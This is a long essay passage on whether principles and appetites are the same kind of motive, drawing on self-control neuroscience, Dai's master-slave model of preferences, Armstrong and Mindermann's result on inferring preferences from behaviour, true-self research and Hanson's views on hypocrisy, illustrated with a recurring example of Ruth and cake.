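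Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, avoided this problem by offering $20 now in every choice and varying only the size and delay of the alternative. Changes in brain activity therefore had to come from the delayed reward. Activity in the areas supposedly responsible for impatience tracked how much that reward was worth to each person. It fell steeply with delay in impatient people and more gently in patient ones.

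This is good evidence against a system that responds only to immediate rewards. It doesn't show why some people are more patient than others, and a separate system might still help people wait by making the delayed reward seem more valuable.

### Dieters in a scanner

Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) looked for such a system in dieters. People rated 50 foods for taste and for healthiness, then chose between each food and one they had rated as neutral. They knew they would have to eat one of their choices. Hare's team compared 19 people who usually controlled themselves, for example by declining tasty junk food, with 18 who didn't.

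The value area tracked how much people in both groups wanted each food. It reflected both health and taste in people with good self-control, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further up and to the side, was more active when people controlled themselves, and it seemed to be connected indirectly to the value area. Hare's team concluded that this region adjusts the value signal so that long-term goals count.

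This could mean that dieters have a single scale on which health can have more or less weight. It could also mean that something outside the scale controls it. Elliot Berkman and colleagues (2017) argue that self-control is just ordinary choice. As *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?* quotes them, "[t]here is nothing unique about self-control." On their account, people choose food by a weighted sum, like the one in the standard model of choices between homes:

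V = (weight of taste × taste) + (weight of health × health)

Suppose someone at the farewell has also brought strawberries. Ruth rates the cake 9 for taste and −4 for health, and the strawberries 5 for taste and 7 for health. The weights add up to 1.

| Weights | Cake | Strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| Taste 0.8, health 0.2 | 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.4 | 4.0 + 1.4 = 5.4 |
| Taste 0.6, health 0.4 | 5.4 − 1.6 = 3.8 | 3.0 + 2.8 = 5.8 |

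With the first set of weights, she chooses the cake. If a colleague then mentions his cholesterol and her attention shifts to health, the second set applies and she chooses the strawberries. The cake still tastes as good to her, and she has learned nothing about either food. She switches once the weight on health exceeds about 0.27.

Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated Hare's experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands in a preregistered study. The value area again tracked what people wanted. Only six people met the original standard for good self-control, so the researchers used a looser one, which 15 met. The value area reflected health in those 15 but not in the other 65, though the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Hare's team hadn't reported a direct comparison between their groups.

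The evidence for an outside controller was weaker still. Scholz and colleagues did not find the expected extra activity in the dorsolateral region when they compared the two groups. Hare's team had also used a method that measures only the spot in the region where each person shows the strongest effect. With this method, the region did seem more active when self-control succeeded than when it failed. But picking the largest difference in each person will produce an effect even from random noise, and Scholz and colleagues got a similar result from white matter, the brain's wiring, where there should have been no difference. The effect disappeared when they averaged activity over the whole dorsolateral region. Evidence that the region was connected to the value area was mixed.

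The replication had only 15 people in its self-control group, so it could have missed a modest effect, but its results favour Berkman's account over Hare's. Scholz and colleagues suggest that people who resisted junk food may have found it less tempting to begin with.

Berkman's account leaves open what sets the weights. A colleague's remark can change them without any effort from Ruth, but she can also change them deliberately by thinking about Friday morning. Nietzsche would say that a drive made her think of it. Someone who thinks reflection has special authority could accept the same sum and the same brain scans as Nietzsche, but reply that the purpose of reflection is to give considerations like health their proper weight.

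### Wanting, liking and approving

People don't always enjoy what they choose. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the urge to get something *wanting* and the pleasure of having it *liking*, and he showed that in rats one can change without the other. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can judge what rats enjoy without giving them a choice. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the reward areas of rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. But they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Electrically stimulating another area made rats eat much more, but they didn't seem to enjoy the food more.

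Even an appetite for sugar has parts, wanting and enjoying, that depend on different brain processes, so the phrase "one kind" is less clear than it sounds. But this doesn't separate principles from appetites, because a campaigner may also badly want justice and get very little pleasure from the campaign meetings.

Alexander proposed adding *approving*, which describes desires and actions that fit a person's view of who they should be. He gave an example for each of the eight possible combinations:

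| Example | Wanting | Liking | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic love | yes | yes | yes |
| Heroin, for an addict | yes | yes | no |
| Disc golf, which he plays daily and finds infuriating | yes | no | yes |
| Coffee, for a friend who no longer enjoys it | yes | no | no |
| Reading non-fiction, which he rarely gets round to | no | yes | yes |
| Working in a soup kitchen | no | no | yes |
| Heroin, for someone who isn't addicted | no | yes | no |
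| Torture | no | no | no |

Alexander thinks approving of an action rewards it, but only slightly. This is enough to get someone to tell her friends she will start learning Swahili today, because talking is easy, but not enough to make her study. Once she has told them, she will look silly if she doesn't study, and this stronger motive may succeed. A dieter who leaves sweets on the supermarket shelf also uses an easy action to avoid a difficult one later. Speaking to the organiser on Monday would do the same for Ruth. One commenter objected that announcing a goal can make people less likely to pursue it, and another suggested that this depends on how specific the goal is.

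Approving looks like the feature that the privileged-reflection view says other drives lack. But Alexander proposes that it works by rewarding actions, as does Byrnes with his approval reward. If so, a defender of the one-kind view can count approving as one more source of reward. Its place in the brain is also much less certain than that of wanting or liking. Berridge could remove wanting and leave liking intact, while Alexander's examples of approving come from thinking about his own life and his friends' lives.

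### Habits and plans

Values can also differ in how the brain arrives at them. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they had eaten some. Rats with little training pressed the lever less in a later test that gave no pellets, so they seemed to be taking account of what pressing would get them. Rats with long training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

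Theorists explain this with the difference between planning and habit, which Cushman also relies on. A planner adds up the possible results:

planned value = Σ (probability of each outcome × its value now)

A habit needs only a stored number, which changes a little after each experience:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α sets how fast the habit learns. Suppose years of farewells have given Ruth a stored value of 8 for taking cake. She then develops an allergy that makes each slice worth −5. If she knows about the allergy, the planned value drops to −5 at once. If α is 0.1, the stored value is still 6.7 after one slice and falls below zero only after ten.

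Something similar may happen with real snacks. David Neal and colleagues (2011) gave people at a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as the fresh, even though they didn't like the stale popcorn. People without the habit ate less of the stale popcorn. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to create habits in people through long training and failed each time, so the pattern found in rats may not fully apply to people.

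The brain may have several ways of valuing things, with none of them used only for the values a person endorses. Appetites can involve planning, as when an alcoholic hides bottles around the house for a later craving. A person can also follow a principle out of habit, like a woman who has avoided pork for thirty years and long ago forgot the argument that persuaded her.

### Does the brain compute value at all?

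Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally uses a common currency. They define value as a single number for how much something is worth, regardless of what else is available. The definition covers wanting but not liking. They accept that the brain may be able to calculate such numbers when it needs to, but think most choices don't require it.

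A thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without putting a value on either. Someone comparing flats can choose the lowest rent and compare sizes only if the rents are equal. In experiments, people often compare options one attribute at a time instead of working out a total value for each. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that the standard weighted sum failed to describe how most of their participants chose.

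Hayden and Niv think brain activity can track value even if nothing in the brain calculates it, and they compare this to a swarm of bees choosing a new home. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout inaccurately checks three or four of these and signals how good the site seems. Sites then compete for followers, and support for one site attracts more support. A scientist measuring the scouts' signals would find a weak correlation with the value of each site, although no bee had calculated that value.

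Hayden and Niv also point out that many supposed value signals depend on what other options are available. In an early study of monkeys, brain cells responded weakly to a reward when the other option was better, and strongly to the same reward when the other option was worse. This looks more like a record of which option the monkey preferred than a measure of value on a fixed scale. Hayden and Niv propose testing whether the cells respond to a new combination of two 0.1 ml offers of juice as they do to a single 0.2 ml offer, which they should if they encode value. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had tried this.

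They suggest that the brain often learns directly what to do. If four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, a learner that strengthens whichever choice turns out better than expected might end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to choose each lever. It would always choose the third lever, which is one of the best, but those tendencies would not show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

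An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) supports this. People learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two other options lost less often. When they later chose between the option that won less often and the option that lost less often, they tended to choose the one that lost. They seemed to have learned which option to pick in each pair rather than what it was worth.

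Defenders of the common currency reply that brain cells can fire only so fast, so they might adjust their range to whatever is on offer and still represent value. Some studies have also found responses that stay stable when the alternatives change. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* argues that evidence from behaviour, response times, computer models and brain imaging all supports the idea. Agreement between methods gives it some support, but Hayden and Niv object that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with it, and using more methods doesn't remove that problem.

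Interfering with the brain is a more direct test, but the results conflict. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found that rats chose much as before when researchers switched off part of the value area. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, stimulated the wider region in monkeys and concluded that it does help compare values. In people, *Economic and social values in the brain* links damage to the value area with indecision and poor financial choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other brain regions also carry value signals. If several regions contribute to choices, switching off one might change very little.

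If Hayden and Niv are right, that is a bigger problem for Ainslie's version of the one-kind view than for shard theory. Ainslie's version requires cake and good mornings to have values that Ruth's brain can add up and compare. In shard theory, reward strengthens dispositions that needn't aim at reward, which is close to what happened with the four levers. So all of a person's values could be drives of the same type even if the brain had no common currency for comparing them.

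### What a shared scale would show

Suppose future experiments found that the brain values both principles and snacks in a common currency. Cake and honesty would then compete on the same scale, and a principle could affect what Ruth did only if it had some weight on that scale. This would count against the idea that reason overrules desires from outside.

A common scale wouldn't show that everything on it came from the same kind of source. A household pays for its rent and its holidays from one bank account, and the statement lists both in pounds without showing that the family owed the rent but chose the holiday. Similarly, the weight Ruth gives to health might come from a judgement about what is worth doing, as Watson thinks, while the weight she gives to taste comes from hunger. Watson could accept the common currency and still say that only the weight she gives to health expresses what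 she values.

Finding separate systems wouldn't prove the privileged-reflection view either. Hunger and thirst depend on partly different brain cells, and nobody concludes from this that one is more truly the person's own. If Ruth's concern for her health depended on its own area of cortex, she would still need a reason to favor it over her other motives.

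## Which values count as a person's own when they conflict?

Ruth's friends disagree about whether to serve cake at her birthday party on Saturday. Suppose neuroscience has given them a complete list of her drives, including how strong each one is and what triggers it. They can predict from the list that if they serve cake, she will eat two slices and regret it on Sunday. They want to give Ruth what she wants, but the list doesn't settle whether her appetite on Saturday or her regret on Sunday should decide that.

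People who hope to build an AI that acts on human preferences face the same problem. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Wei Dai (2009) invented a simple creature to test their proposals on.

### One creature, three answers

The creature has two parts, which Dai calls the master and the slave. The master stands for the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. It can't move the body, but it can give the slave pleasure or pain, and it can rewrite the slave's aims. The slave stands for the conscious mind. It controls everything the creature does and says, and it wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the master has most recently made it want. Normally it has no idea what the master is doing. (In Alexander's later version, the unconscious part controls behaviour.)

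Suppose the master makes the slave obsessed with number theory, because a good mathematician can win status. Years later, politics offers more status, and the slave suddenly becomes convinced that abstract mathematics is a waste of time. It goes into politics and philanthropy and sincerely says it wants to help people. Once it has secure power, the master may delete the altruism. Dai thinks this explains why power corrupts people who honestly wanted it for good ends, and why people's interests vary so much and can change for no apparent reason. He admits his model ignores akrasia.

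If we wanted to help this creature, whose preferences should we serve? Dai considers three answers and has doubts about each:

- **The whole creature's.** This makes the master's aims the real ones, and number theory only a means to them. Any mind contains routines that pursue small goals of their own, and nobody counts those goals among the mind's true preferences. But the slave is supposed to be conscious and the master isn't, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The slave could also rebel, for example by building an altruistic AI and switching it on before the master could remove its altruism.
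- **The slave's.** These aren't stable. We would get number theory if we asked one year and philanthropy if we asked another, and Dai thinks it is wrong for the answer to depend on the date.
- **A compromise between the two.** Dai attributes this answer to Robin Hanson and says he isn't sure he understands the reasons for it.

A compromise also needs a rule for how much each part counts. Suppose a post in mathematics is worth 10 to the slave and 2 to the master, while a post in politics is worth 1 to the slave and 9 to the master. If w is the weight we give the master, the posts are worth

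mathematics = 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

politics = 9w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 8w

Politics comes out ahead when w is above 9/16 (about 0.56). Studying the creature more closely wouldn't tell us what w should be, because w is our judgment of how much each part ought to count.

Michael Vassar, replying to Dai, doubted that people have a master of this kind. He thought the master in the story was really evolution, which can't adjust a person's life as it unfolds. If something in us could turn pain off whenever that served its goals, he argued, torture wouldn't hurt. He also thought mathematics was an unlikely route to status or sex, and suggested that a general tendency to become obsessed with whatever other people encourage could have misfired and produced mathematicians. When someone objected that Isaac Newton gained plenty of status, others replied that few mathematicians do and that Newton had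 no children.

If Vassar is right, the first answer is much less attractive, because evolution doesn't want anything, so ignoring it would leave nobody's wishes unmet. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly suggested thinking of a human being as a slave whose masters are dead. Pleasure and pain still drive our behavior, but they no longer serve any coherent plan outside the conditions in which they evolved.

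Vassar also asked why randomness should count against the slave's preferences. People often meet their partners by chance, and most don't love them less on reflection. That is true, but a man who met his wife by chance and stayed with her is different from a man whose love moves to somebody else whenever his social position changes. Dai's number theorist is more like the second man. Another commenter gave a different reason not to fix the conscious part's aims at any one date. A young boy whose aims were fixed would always want sweets and computer games and always think girls were icky. So we need some way to tell growing up from manipulation, which can both feel like a revelation.

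Yudkowsky asked what the slave would say we should do if we told it about the master. Dai replied that this was one of his questions too. The question matters because a defender of reflection would want to know what the slave still endorsed after learning how it came to have its aims, rather than simply accept what it says today.

### The drinker who says he was a fool

Alexander had sided with the conscious part earlier the same year, in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* He was responding to the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks much talk about self-control is an effort to sound respectable. Caplan imagines a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. Even if the man prefers whiskey to his family, he won't say so, because people are harsher on a sinner who isn't sorry. By saying he was a fool, he gets some pity and can go on drinking.

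On the ordinary view, this man really wants to stop drinking, and something unconscious takes over his actions. On the cynical view, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind sends false signals. Alexander argues that these are the same theory. In both, the conscious part determines what the man says and the unconscious part determines what he does. They differ only in which part is treated as his real self.

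This holds only if the man believes what he says. If he were knowingly lying, he would presumably stop trying to give up alcohol when nobody was watching. Alexander says he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and that he never secretly thinks he would rather be browsing the internet. He concedes that readers have only his word for it.

Alexander sided with the conscious mind, arguing that it can reason, respond to morality and have experiences, while the unconscious mind can't. Hanson objected that this was the conscious mind's opinion of itself. Alexander replied that one could dismiss any belief that way, including the belief that creationists are wrong about evolution. He also gave reasons for his choice. His unconscious mind makes him flee haunted houses although he knows there are no ghosts. It cares more about one photogenic American than about a starving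 Ethiopian. And because he has obsessive-compulsive disorder, it sometimes demands that he close a door eighty-two times, which he saw no reason to respect.

Caplan would call even this a preference, since someone who compulsively washes his hands would stop if you held a gun to his head. A commenter pointed out that someone with a broken foot might also climb the stairs at gunpoint. Another defended Caplan by suggesting that compulsive people want an unusual degree of certainty, for example that their hands are clean. That may fit some cases, but a commenter with the disorder described having to touch a red dish on the way out the back door for fear their mother would die otherwise, while knowing that the dish made no difference.

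Compulsions are the best examples for Alexander's side. They don't show that the conscious part is generally wiser, and Huckleberry Finn, whose conscience told him to turn Jim in, is a counterexample. Hanson didn't claim the unconscious is right, either. He said he favoured making peace between the conflicting parts of oneself.

pjeby, who had also criticized Alexander's other model, rejected the idea of two sides. The drinker wants to drink, and he also wants people not to think that he prefers drinking. Both are wants within a single system, and he would do better to find out what the drink gives him and look for another way to get it. This is good advice, and it fits the one-kind view. But if no other way exists, the man's friends still have to decide whether to pour him a whiskey.

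Two years later, Alexander defended his position again, arguing that negotiation makes sense only with a party that can understand a deal and keep it, which the unconscious can't. He compared concessions to the unconscious to controlled burns, which fire crews allow in order to prevent worse fires, not to be fair to the fire. He also admitted that his writing was biased toward his conscious mind. Everyone who writes on this subject has the same bias, because people write with their conscious minds. This is a reason to check such arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

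### Why watching Ruth can't settle it

Caplan relies on the economists' idea of *revealed preference*, that choices show what people want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in their 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that choices alone can't show this. Commenters on Dai's post had come close to the same idea. One proposed finding a creature's aims by going through every possible set of aims, and every way of pursuing them, until a combination matched its behavior. But people pursue their aims imperfectly, so the search has to include flawed ways of pursuing them, and then very different aims can match the same behavior.

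Armstrong and Mindermann divide behaviour into two parts:

behaviour = planner(reward)

The reward is a full statement of what someone values, with a number for each outcome. The planner is whatever turns those values into actions, including the person's habits, mistakes and weaknesses. We see only the behaviour and have to work out both of the others. Suppose Ruth asks the organiser on Monday not to cut her a slice, and on Thursday she eats one. All of these pairs predict exactly that:

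| What Ruth values | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| Her health, more than cake | Sensibly, except when cake is within reach |
| Refusing cake on Monday and eating it on Thursday | Perfectly |
| Accepting cake on Monday and leaving it on Thursday | Perversely, by always choosing what she values least |
| Nothing at all | By following fixed habits |

The third row works because choosing the largest number gives the same result as reversing the signs and choosing the smallest. If cake is worth 60 to Ruth and skipping it is worth 50, a perfect planner takes the cake. A perverse planner also takes it if the values are −60 and −50, because −60 is the lower value.

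Watching her for longer wouldn't show what she values, because we could explain whatever she does next either as perfect success at getting what she values or as complete failure to get the opposite. Her regret on Sunday doesn't settle the question either, since it is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against her own values might regret exactly the things that went well.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't settle which account is right by choosing the simplest one that fits, as scientists usually do with theories. Once we have described what Ruth does, adding that she values doing exactly that makes the description only slightly longer. The perverse account is only a couple of minus signs longer than its opposite. Most people would believe the account in the first row, but it is probably more complicated than the others because it has to specify where her conduct falls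 short of her values.

To choose between the two rows, we need an assumption that doesn't come from observing behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. We might assume that a choice is a mistake if the person regrets it when calm and takes steps to avoid repeating it, which favours the first row. Or we might assume that people always choose what they value, which favours the second. Revealed preference relies on this second assumption, so Caplan can't use the drinker's conduct as independent evidence for it.

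This result concerns only what follows from behaviour alone. It doesn't make all four rows equally believable, and nobody who met Ruth would take the third one seriously. People interpret one another successfully every day, presumably because they share many assumptions about which actions count as slips. Brain research could also help, since a brain that worked out what was best and then did the opposite ought to look unusual. It would help less with the first two rows, because if a scan showed that health counted for less in Ruth's choice once the cake was within reach, people could still disagree about whether that was a lapse or a change in what she wanted.

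The result is equally a problem for anyone who hopes that people's conduct will confirm the values they endorse on reflection. If Ruth refused cake for the rest of her life, it could be because she valued her health, or because she loved cake but always feared what her friends would think if she ate it.

### Seeing oneself in other people

One assumption people seem to make is that a person's true self is good. In the first study of *Value Judgments and the True Self*, by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014), participants judged whether someone's behaviour reflected their *true self*, the person they really are deep down. Participants were more likely to say it did when they considered the behaviour morally good than when they considered it bad.

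This might have meant only that people expect others to be decent. The second study therefore looked at observers' own moral values and found that these influenced what they saw as another person's true self. A third study tested whether people were really favouring feelings over beliefs, or the reverse, and found that they favoured the good side whether a feeling or a belief was behind the behaviour.

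Knobe gives the example of a devout Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. One could say that his principles are his real self and the attraction is a temptation, or that the attraction is his real self and the principles are something he learned in church. Given the same information about him, liberals tend to give the second answer and conservatives the first.

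Nina Strohminger, Knobe and Newman reviewed this research in *The True Self: A Psychological Concept Distinct from the Self* (2017). They argue that people in several cultures think of the true self as good, whether it is their own or someone else's. They doubt that science could find such a self, because people can keep believing in it however badly someone behaves.

These findings discredit the common habit of talking about a person's "real" self. When one of Ruth's friends says that the real Ruth wants to be healthy, and another says that the real Ruth loves a party, neither knows anything about her that the other doesn't, and each may be describing what they would like her to want.

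They don't refute Frankfurt's theory, which depends on the desires Ruth sides with and not on what her friends approve of. But they do weaken some of the support for it, because philosophers test such theories on imaginary cases, and most readers of Frankfurt's example disapprove of heroin addiction. Consider a man whose church taught him that dancing is sinful. He sides wholeheartedly with the teaching, but at weddings he gives in to the urge to dance. His desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, so Frankfurt should say that the urge to dance doesn't represent him. Many readers will feel that it does, and if so, their agreement about the addict may come more from their disapproval of heroin than from Frankfurt's theory.

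The same suspicion applies to Huck. Modern readers think he was right to help Jim, and they see his impulse to help as the real Huck. When the novel came out in the 1880s, a reader who still thought slavery was right might have seen Huck's conscience as his real self. Arpaly can say this reader would have been wrong, since in her theory, whether an act deserves praise depends on what is actually right. Her claim that Huck's act was praiseworthy still stands, but readers' sense that it expressed his deepest self is poor evidence that it did.

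One could also accept that people's values influence their judgments about who someone really is, and see nothing wrong with that. Calling someone a real friend is partly praise, and it would be strange to object that people's standards of friendship affect whom they call one. Perhaps "the real Ruth" is similar, and her friends are disagreeing about how she ought to live. The phrase would then be legitimate, but they couldn't settle that disagreement by appealing to who she really is.

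Ruth's own case is a little different because she is observing herself. If she locates her true self in the side she approves of, she will identify with the wants she endorses, which is roughly what Frankfurt said people do. So this ordinary habit gives the same answer as his theory when people apply it to themselves, but is much less reliable when they apply it to others.

### Does it matter where a value came from?

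Suppose Ruth discovers that she began to care about her health because her friends admire people who run marathons. A cynic could argue as follows:

1. Ruth cares about health because caring about it won her status.
2. The same process would have made her care about anything her friends admired, whether or not it was worth caring about.
3. So the fact that she cares about health is no sign that health is worth caring about.
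4. So her concern has no authority, and what she really wants is status.

Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*. Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), separates its premise about what caused a belief from its premise that the cause has no connection with the truth. The argument is strongest against someone like Watson, who thinks that valuing something means judging it good. A judgement can be mistaken, and learning that you would have made it whether or not it was true is a reason to doubt it. The argument has less force against Hume, who thought that passions don't represent anything. If he is right, Ruth's concern can't be true or false.

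Even against Watson, step 4 goes too far. If you learned the capital of Australia from a dream, you should stop trusting the dream, but you can still look at a map. Likewise, Ruth can ask whether health is worth having, and remember that illness is painful and kept her father in bed for a month. The cynic will answer that her dislike of pain and her love for her father have causes too. According to Hanson's *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, most people's values are a mixture of their local culture, genetic personality, experiences and perhaps some thinking.

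But if having such causes deprives a value of authority, it does so for every value. Natural selection gave Ruth her taste for sugar regardless of whether sugar was worth eating, and her wish for status came about in the same way. A cynic can consistently say that none of her wants has any authority, but then he can't claim that status is what she really wants.

In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard and Hanson argue about what such discoveries should change. Callard points out that sexual desire evolved because it produces children, but people who learn this and don't want children don't lose interest in sex. She learns nothing from the explanation about what she is seeking. Hanson thinks such knowledge can gradually change people's desires. He thinks medicine does more to show caring than to improve health, so he worries less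 about whether he sees a doctor today or tomorrow when he is ill, and pays more attention to caring and being cared for.

The two examples differ in why people want the thing. People want to see a doctor mainly because they expect it to make them better, so if Hanson's disputed claim about medicine is right, the visit achieves less than they thought. That would be a good reason to want it less, although following this as a rule would be dangerous for someone with chest pain. People don't usually want sex as a means to children, so learning where the desire came from doesn't change their reason for wanting it. In the terms of de Font-Reaulx's formula, the discovery about medicine changes what an outcome leads to, not what it is worth in itself.

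A reviewer of *The Elephant in the Brain*, writing on the blog Bayesian Investor in 2018, says he used to think he argued about politics to improve the world. One of Hanson's papers persuaded him that he was mostly showing off, and he then noticed that the arguments did little for his status either. He found better ways to help the world and sought status more through writing book reviews. Learning about his motives led him to give up arguing about politics, but he kept the value he had used to justify it.

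A value's origin can also help predict how long it will last. If status still sustains Ruth's concern for her health, she may lose interest in running when her friends take up wine tasting, as Dai's mathematician lost interest in numbers. It would help her to know this before paying for five years at a gym. If she keeps running after her friends stop, status may explain how her concern began, but it no longer explains much about why she has it.

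Hanson doubts that people can easily show that they have left status behind. Imagine a donor who keeps a gift so secret that there is only a 1 per cent chance of anyone finding out. If people would give her 100 times the usual credit for such modesty, the credit she can expect is

0.01 × 100 = 1

which is exactly what she would have got for giving openly. The arithmetic is right, but it needs admirers who multiply their praise in just this proportion, and Hanson gives no evidence that they do. It also makes the theory hard to test, since both open and secret gifts would then count as bids for status.

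Callard isn't much troubled by mixed motives. She wouldn't want to betray a friend, and she would also want the friend to know that she hadn't. Likewise, she sees nothing unreasonable in someone who gives to charity and would like people to know it. This seems right, because wanting credit would discredit the donor's concern for the poor only if the concern disappeared whenever the credit did. We can't infer from the general theory whether that is true of a particular donor.

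### Giving up one hypocrisy at a time

In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson advise people who want to stop being hypocrites to start with a single area, such as charity. They say that people have "a limited budget for self-improvement", and that a vow to live up to every ideal at once would usually go badly. The mind's press secretary would probably have made the vow without enough support from the rest of the mind.

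Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose Ruth has 20 chances a week to fall short of her ideals, and each time she has a 95 per cent chance of doing what she should. Her chance of a perfect week is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If Ruth chooses one area, with two such occasions a week, her chance of keeping the vow all week is 0.95², or about 0.90. If Ainslie is right that people keep resolutions because they expect to go on keeping them, a vow that she breaks in two weeks out of three will soon give her no reason to resist anything.

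The reviewer thought the advice was about 95 per cent right, but he suggested being honest about one's motives first with the people one trusts most, and then gradually with more people. He found that if he could admit to someone that he had selfish reasons for giving to charity, he could usually also admit that he blogged for status. Such admissions were easier at a meeting of people interested in rationality than in a hiking group. But as Simler and Hanson point out, honesty with one group makes it harder to hide things from others.

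A defender of reflection could accept all this as advice about tactics. The disagreement starts over what Ruth should conclude when she fails. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, Hanson wrote that people can end their hypocrisy either by living up to their ideals or by admitting that they care less about them than they thought. He observed that most people try to live up to their ideals but mainly deceive themselves more, like the donor who has read one article saying that his charity works. Hanson expected that people who became more honest would mostly admit to low motives, because that is easier than acquiring higher ones.

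Yudkowsky objected in the comments. He accepted that his mind is a large system, that the pressures in it don't all work as he would wish, and that he may be wrong about what causes his actions. He said that his ideals were still the ones he had chosen, and that these facts meant he now had to enforce his decision. Hanson replied that he was advising people to accept that their motives are less ideal than they wish.

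Hanson and Yudkowsky can both be right, because Hanson was talking about what moves people and Yudkowsky about what they have decided to aim at. If Ruth eats cake every Thursday, she should admit that she cares less about her health than she used to claim, but she needn't conclude that she was wrong to want to care more. She could end the hypocrisy by announcing that she doesn't care about her health, but she would be no healthier. Hallsworth argues in *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse* that an endless hunt for contradictions distorts the problems people are trying to solve, as it would here.

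Ruth also has to decide where to start. She could start where improvement would win her the most praise, and her wish for status would help motivate her. Or she could start with the failing that does the most harm, even if nobody would notice the improvement. To identify that failing, she has to rely on her own judgement about what matters, as the defender of reflection has been asking her to do.
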